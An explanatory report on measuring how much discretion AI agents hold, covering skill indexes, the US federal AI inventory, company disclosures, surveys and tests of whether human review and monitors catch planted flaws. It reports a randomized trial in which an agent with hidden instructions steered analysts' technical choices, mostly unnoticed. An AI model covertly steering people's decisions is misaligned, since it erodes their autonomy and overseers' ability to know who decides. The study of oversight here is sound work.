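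The index rises with pay in most occupations but falls with pay in those that require the most education. Lee and colleagues use regressions to compare occupations whose tasks current AI tools can speed up equally well. Among occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree, one that pays twice as much as another scores about 0.025 higher. The increase is about 0.016 among those that require a high school education or less, but among those that require at least a master's degree, the higher-paying occupation scores about 0.013 lower. A separate set of about 53,000 skills from Manus, another marketplace, gave similar results.

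Highly paid experts may find it hard to write down what they do, or they may prefer not to. Lee and colleagues suggest repeating the index to find out which. If the gap closed as agents improved, difficulty would be the better explanation, but if it persisted, the experts would more likely be choosing not to describe their work.

Repeating the index would not show whether people were delegating more overall, because it averages over all skills. If the number of skills doubled and the mix stayed the same, no occupation's score would change. A score can even fall while people write more skills for that occupation. Suppose an accountant's task has a similarity of 0.6 to bookkeeping skills and 0.1 to coding skills. With 100 bookkeeping skills and 900 coding skills, its average is

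0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15

A year later there are 300 bookkeeping skills and 5,700 coding skills. The average is now

0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.125

The task's score has dropped even though the number of bookkeeping skills has tripled. Publishing the number of skills that closely match each occupation's tasks would avoid this problem.

Lee and colleagues compare only the descriptions, but the full instructions may be more useful for measuring discretion. They are probably the closest public equivalent to the text of a law. Coders could draw a random sample of new skills each month and record which decisions the instructions leave to the agent and which constraints they impose. GitHub keeps old versions of files, so coders could also see whether authors later tightened or loosened the instructions. They would need other sources to find out how many people use each skill and which permissions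 those people give their agents.

### The US federal inventory

Governments can try to list all their AI systems instead of sampling them. The White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (OMB, 2025) requires US agencies to report their uses of AI every year, including planned, trial and recently retired ones. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, as is most basic and applied research. Agencies may also report common commercial uses together instead of individually, unless they are high-impact. These common uses include writing code and booking travel, two of the more likely jobs for agents.

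GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 3,611 entries for the 2025 inventory, 105 percent more than the 1,757 it gives for 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the growth at 69 percent, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. Agencies probably added entries to the 2024 inventory after the first count. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, found that entries at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024.

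Much of the latest growth came from a change in reporting. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a spokeswoman said the agency had started including research uses and had not greatly changed its use of AI. Without NASA, the total would have grown by about 50 percent instead of 69. Where agencies gave the stage of development, nearly 60 percent of uses were still planned or on trial.

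Agencies must flag high-impact uses in the inventory, but the test for the flag changed between 2024 and 2025, which complicates using it for a stakes-weighted series. In 2024, the flag applied to AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting people's rights or safety. In 2025, the AI had to be "the principal basis" for a decision or action. The flagged share fell from 16.5 percent of entries to 12.3 percent. Brookings found 32 uses that lost the flag, including systems that help FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first.

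Agencies also listed 110 uses that they had presumed to be high-impact but decided were not. Counting these would bring the 2025 share to 555 / 3,611, or 15.4 percent. Also leaving out NASA, which has only one high-impact use, would bring it to about 17 percent. The share therefore fell by a quarter or rose slightly, depending on whether one counts this new category and NASA's research projects. What counts as high-impact may change again. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the federal personnel office thinks AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably doesn't need the extra safeguards.

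The new test also mixes stakes with discretion. A system that advises on arrests may have very high stakes, but it is not flagged if officers rely mainly on other evidence. If the number of flags rose, readers could not tell whether agencies were using AI for more serious decisions or relying on it more heavily. Asking separately how serious the decision is and how much the AI decides would solve this.

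For high-impact uses in full operation, agencies must already report in the inventory whether there is an independent review, continuing monitoring, a fail-safe and a way for people to appeal, and how they consulted users and the public. If a system had three of these five constraints, its constraint ratio on this list would be 0.6. But the inventory has no field for how many decisions the system makes without a person's approval, so the delegation ratio can't be calculated from it. The answers are also incomplete. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about risks.

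The inventory still has features that a register of agents could copy. Agencies must keep a retired use on the list for one more year, which helps distinguish withdrawals from gaps in reporting. They must also tell OMB within 30 days if they waive or restore a safeguard, so the records can show changes to systems already in use. But following a system from year to year requires a stable identifier, which some agencies don't provide. Brookings had to match entries by agency and name, which worked for just over 1,000 of them.

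### Disclosures by AI companies

AI companies' own research is a small part of the economy, but the decisions that agents make there could affect every later model. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divides this research into doing the work, reviewing it and making the larger decisions. It concludes that companies have handed agents almost all of the work and much of the review, while people still make most of the larger decisions.

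Companies publish some figures voluntarily. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February 2026. Leading means that Claude does most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct it and approve the results. OpenAI reports how often its agents succeed at different kinds of task, but not how independently they work, so the two companies' figures can't go into one series.

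A single percentage can also hide a line of research that agents run almost alone. Suppose a company has ten lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. AI could lead two or three tasks in every line, or all ten tasks in two lines and six elsewhere. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* therefore proposes that companies report how autonomous agents are in each kind of task, on a scale from 0 to 5, and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

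Two other proposed disclosures are closer to the discretion score. One is a list of decisions that only people may authorise. A common list might contain eight decisions, such as whether to start a large training run, release a model or weaken the monitoring of agents. A company that reserved six of them for people would have a delegation ratio of 2/8, or 0.25. If it reserved only four the next year, the ratio would rise to 0.5. As with any discretion score, every company would have to use the same list.

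The other is the amount of computing power that agents may use for experiments without approval. This is similar to a spending limit, and companies could report it as a share of their total research computing power. It would show changes in the limit, which the constraint ratio misses. But an agent has less discretion with a large allowance for one fixed test than with a small allowance for any experiment it chooses.

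The proposal also includes a test of whether human authorisation is an effective check in practice. Companies would insert deliberately flawed proposals among those from agents and record how many the staff rejected. If staff rejected 45 out of 50 one year and 30 out of 50 the next, agents would probably have gained influence over decisions that humans still formally made. The US Transportation Security Administration runs a similar test by adding images of fictitious weapons to airport X-ray screens. Such tests may overstate how often staff catch flaws, since people tend to be more careful when they suspect a test.

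A similar test would measure how many planted errors get past both AI monitors and human reviewers. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of the flagged ones. People therefore read at most about one transcript in a million, but the constraint ratio would count this the same as full human review.

For a society-wide series, these disclosures could cover nearly all of one small, high-stakes group of deployments, but no agents in hospitals, banks or shops. Companies might also give some of the figures only to government officials in confidence, and the public series could then include at most a combined total. Statisticians would also need outside checks, because each company would be rating its own agents. But the test with planted proposals could be useful well outside AI research. For example,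 a bank could plant a few bad loans among those its agent recommends and publish the share of them that its loan officers reject.

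## Surveys of firms and a trial of who decides

Provider logs, public tools and government inventories each miss many firms. A survey can reach firms whichever company's models they use, even if they run agents on their own computers. It can also reach firms without agents, which count toward a society-wide average. Suppose 10 percent of a country's firms use agents, with an average discretion score of 0.30. A year later 25 percent use them, but the new users give their agents less discretion, so the average among users falls to 0.20. AI providers would see discretion fall by a third, but the average across all firms, scoring those without agents as 0, would rise from 0.03 to 0.05.

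### Official figures on AI use

Surveys by statistical offices are a good place to start because these offices can draw random samples from their business registers. *The autonomy paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026) reports figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, that put the share of firms using AI at 8.7 percent in 2023 and 20.2 percent in 2025. These figures cover AI of every kind, so a bakery that writes adverts with a chatbot counts as much as a bank whose agents approve loans.

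The US Census Bureau and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, also survey firms about AI. It isn't clear whether any of these official surveys yet covers agents separately, or covers decisions that take effect without a person's approval.

A useful survey question would cover a few common decisions, such as refunds, payments to suppliers and software changes. For each one, the firm would estimate how many cases an agent decides alone, how many a person approves on an agent's recommendation, and how many a person decides without an agent. The answers would give a rough delegation ratio for firms of every kind. They would also show how many decisions people formally approve but may not really make.

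### A 19-point drop in a month

AI companies and trade publications ask more specific questions, but of less representative groups. Anthropic and a partner surveyed over 500 technical leaders in late 2025 for *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*. Eighty percent said their investments in agents were already bringing measurable returns. This figure doesn't show how much firms let agents decide, and it comes from a company that sells models for agents to run on.

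The technology news site VentureBeat gets much closer to measuring discretion by asking whether agents may change software already in use without a person reviewing the change. In August 2026, 56 percent of respondents at organisations with agents either allowed this for certain changes that had passed automated tests or were building systems to allow it within a year, down from 75 percent in July (Plumb, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, 2026).

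Chance is an unlikely explanation for a drop that big. About 118 of the 140 August respondents worked for organisations with agents. If n such people answered in July, and both groups were random samples, the 95 percent margin of error on the drop would be

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / n + 0.56 × 0.44 / 118)

which is 12 points if n was also 118. The margin would reach 19 points only if about 25 people or fewer had answered in July.

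However, neither group was a random sample. Both consisted of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to respond, and the two months had different respondents. In August, 53 percent had the final say on buying AI, compared with 44 percent in July, but this difference can't explain the drop. The figure fell from 88 to 61 percent among final decision-makers and, if they made up the same share of respondents at organisations with agents, from about 65 to 50 percent among everyone else. With July's answers and August's share of final decision-makers, the overall figure would have risen slightly, to 77 percent.

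The groups may have differed in other ways, though. The share using OpenAI's own tools for testing agents went from 31 to 59 percent in the same month. Companies rarely adopt new software that quickly, so the August respondents probably came from a different set of firms.

The question's wording is a bigger problem for a series, because it combines what firms allow with what they plan to allow. In August, 32 percent already allowed unreviewed changes, though only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24 percent were working towards it. If July's 75 percent was the same 32 percent plus another 43 percent with plans, then firms had shelved plans but no agent had lost discretion. Firms had some reason to be careful, since 61 percent of respondents whose organisations test AI before release had in the past year seen an agent or AI feature pass the tests and then cause a failure that affected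 customers.

The drop is probably a mixture of shelved plans and different respondents, so it is weak evidence that firms took authority away from agents over the summer. Asking the same firms every quarter would measure changes much more precisely. If 118 firms answered twice, and 10 percent switched from yes to no while 5 percent switched from no to yes, the margin of error on the change would be about 7 points instead of 12. The survey should also ask about current permissions and plans separately, and ask how many agents each permission covers, because a firm with one unsupervised agent now counts the same as a firm with a thousand.

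### Checking answers against usage

People may not know, or may not admit, how much they leave to an agent. Anthropic can partly check this because its Economic Index Survey, launched in April 2026, links people's answers to their use of Claude. The company invited a random sample of users and left out those with fewer than five sessions between mid-May and early June. The final sample was about 9,700 people.

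The link shows who is delegating, which researchers can only infer from the task when they have logs alone. Managers were 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4 percent of sessions. Managers evidently use Claude for a lot of other work, such as writing code or preparing documents. A series that assigned each session to the occupation that normally does the task would attribute much of managers' delegation to programmers and clerks.

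Respondents in computing jobs made up about 30 percent of the sample, compared with 4 percent of US employment. Weighting can correct for this. Suppose people in computing jobs hand over whole tasks in 50 percent of their sessions and everyone else does so in 30 percent. The raw average is 36 percent, but it falls to 31 percent when computing jobs are weighted down to their share of US employment. Weighting reduces precision only slightly, leaving the sample equivalent to about 7,300 equally weighted answers. But it can't make up for the absence of people who don't use Claude. The nurses in the sample use Claude fairly often, so giving their answers more weight doesn't make those answers typical of nurses in general.

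The survey's questions are also more about ability than permission. Respondents estimated what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own, now and in a year, and close to six in ten gave a higher answer for next year. People who hand over more whole tasks gave higher estimates. Anthropic suggests that they may have learned from experience what Claude can do, or that they may have handed over more because they believed in it from the start. Asking people which decisions they reserve for themselves would be more useful for measuring discretion, since researchers could compare the answers with what happened in the sessions.

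### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Even a perfect record of who approved each decision may not show whose judgment determined it. Tony Bader, a technology executive writing for the World Economic Forum, gives the example of a recruiter who approves a shortlist drawn up by AI. The recruiter's approval shows who is accountable, but the AI has already chosen which applicants deserve attention.

In October 2026, Anthropic published a randomized trial that puts a number on this kind of influence. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 professionals who estimate causes and effects from data to analyse a farm advice programme for a fictional cooperative. They worked with Claude Code for about an hour and then recommended whether to extend the programme to all farms or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of roughly 3 to 4 percent but had not defined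 productivity. Each analyst faced five decisions, and Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the two defensible options for each:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per dollar of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time in enrolled and other farms | Levels of productivity, adjusted for other differences |
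| Farms covered | Those enrolled in the programme | All members |
| Weight of each farm | Equal | In proportion to production |
| Recommendation | Extend the programme | End it |

For every analyst and every decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, never to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. The analysts did not know about the coin flips, and according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), none of them guessed.

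On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time. Someone who ignored the agent completely would match a coin flip half the time, so there are two ways to describe its influence:

- When the agent favoured an option, 86 percent chose it, and when it favoured the alternative, about 14 percent did. The difference is 72 points. So in roughly 72 percent of cases, the analyst would have chosen differently if the coin had landed the other way, assuming that nobody picked an option just to defy the agent.
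- Whatever the analysts would have chosen alone, it would have matched the coin 50 percent of the time. The agent's preference therefore changed about 86 − 50 = 36 percent of the decisions.

In many decisions the analysts had no view for the agent to change. The agent stated its preference first in 77 percent of decisions, and in 39 percent the analysts neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Among analysts who had taken a side, 60 percent switched when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed.

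The agent's preference had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation, moving it by 17 points, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.069). However, the coin flips for the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82 percent of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. Herdagdelen and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the 86 percent figure, but it still suggests that an agent can largely determine an outcome through choices that look technical.

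The analysts remembered most of their decisions correctly, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. A survey that asked these analysts who had made the decisions would have recorded most of the decisions as made by humans.

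### How far the result applies

The 86 percent figure comes from comparing agents with opposite preferences, and random assignment makes that evidence strong. The comparison with eleven other analysts who worked without AI is much weaker, because they had chosen to do so, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious errors in method or code in 55 percent of their analyses and 6 percent of those done with the agent, with median times of 90 and 65 minutes. Those percentages would be six analyses out of eleven and three out of fifty. The agent may well have prevented mistakes, but people who turn down AI may also differ in skill or in how they like to work.

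The trial has limits that Herdagdelen and colleagues acknowledge. It used a single task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. An agricultural economist might have had firmer views on how to measure a farm's productivity. Nearly a third of the analysts had two years of experience or less. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had begun, though that could not explain an effect as large as 72 points.

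The most important difference from ordinary work is that the agent had instructions to argue for one side. Without them, it would still not have been neutral, though it might have set out both options more evenly. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned preference, it settled on the same five options in 91 percent of runs.

The agent's influence could matter more across a whole society than it did in the trial. There, it pushed different analysts in different directions, so its effects largely cancelled out. In ordinary use, it would push nearly everyone the same way. If analysts working alone would have split evenly between two methods, and they deferred to the agent as often as in the trial, 86 percent would end up with the method it favours. Each would have approved the choice, and many would consider it their own.

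### Good advice and lost decisions

Many people would object that taking good advice is not the same as giving up a decision, since a patient who follows a surgeon's recommendation has still decided to have the operation. The analysts could have rejected any suggestion, and neither option was wrong. If the agent also saved them from serious errors, deferring to it was sensible.

A coin flip decided which option the agent argued for, so the analysts can't have agreed because the agent had found the better one. If the coin had landed the other way, the agent would have argued for the alternative, and most of the analysts would have accepted that too. The trial can't show that they were foolish to agree.

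There is also evidence that people follow bad advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could answer hard questions or decline to. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the advice almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet nearly twice as confident. The results show that people's willingness to follow advice depends only partly on whether it is good. They don't show that AI makes people less accurate overall, because the advice was wrong by design. When correct answers earned money and wrong ones cost money, people followed the AI less, so deference may be lower where people bear the consequences of their own mistakes.

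A discretion score doesn't depend on the quality of the decisions. Epstein and O'Halloran count airline safety provisions as delegated when Congress leaves them to experts, whether or not that is wise. A series on agents should likewise record whose judgment settled a matter without assessing whether the arrangement was good.

A narrower version of the objection does seem right. A person loses little if the agent recommends what they would have chosen anyway. On that view, the relevant figure from the trial is 36 percent of decisions rather than 72.

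### Adjusting the score for influence

The choice between those figures can change the direction of a series. Let r be the share of decisions that the agent makes alone and a the share that it recommends and a person approves. Let s be the agent's sway, the fraction of approved decisions that its recommendation settles. Then

exercised discretion = (r + a × s) × (1 − f)

where f is the constraint ratio, leaving out approval so that it doesn't count twice. If s is 0, every approved decision belongs to the person who approved it, and the formula gives the granted discretion score.

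Suppose an insurer's agent decides 20 percent of claims alone in year 1 and recommends a decision on another 30 percent. In year 2, after some complaints, the insurer lets it decide only 10 percent alone, but staff like its recommendations and now ask for them on 60 percent of claims. Five of the ten constraint types apply in both years, so f = 0.5.

| Sway over approved decisions, s | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
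|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (approval means a person decided) | 0.100 | 0.050 | −50% |
| 0.36 (decisions that the advice changed) | 0.154 | 0.158 | +3% |
| 0.72 (decisions that opposite advice would reverse) | 0.208 | 0.266 | +28% |

The insurer has formally halved its agent's discretion, but the agent may have as much influence as before, or more. The granted score and the adjusted score move in the same direction only if s is below a third. It is not known whether staff at an insurer defer as much as the analysts did. Most claims probably have a clearer right answer than the choices in the trial, which would reduce the agent's influence.

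The adjustment can also create a trend when no permission has changed. If the insurer had kept its year 1 arrangements but s had risen from 0.36 to 0.50, because the agent had become more persuasive or the staff busier, the score would have risen from 0.154 to 0.175. Granted and exercised discretion should therefore be separate lines. A regulator can see from the granted line whether firms have tightened their rules, and from the exercised line whether the tightening made any difference.

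To draw the exercised line, firms would have to measure s regularly, which they could do without giving their agents hidden instructions. The insurer could have staff decide a random sample of claims before they see the agent's recommendation. If staff agree with the agent on 60 percent of those claims, and on 90 percent of claims where they see its recommendation first, the recommendation is changing about 30 percent of the approved decisions. The insurer would need about 800 claims in each group to estimate this within 4 percentage points, and it could repeat the exercise every year. For close calls, it could also have the agent make the best case for both options and see whether staff still choose the one the agent prefers.
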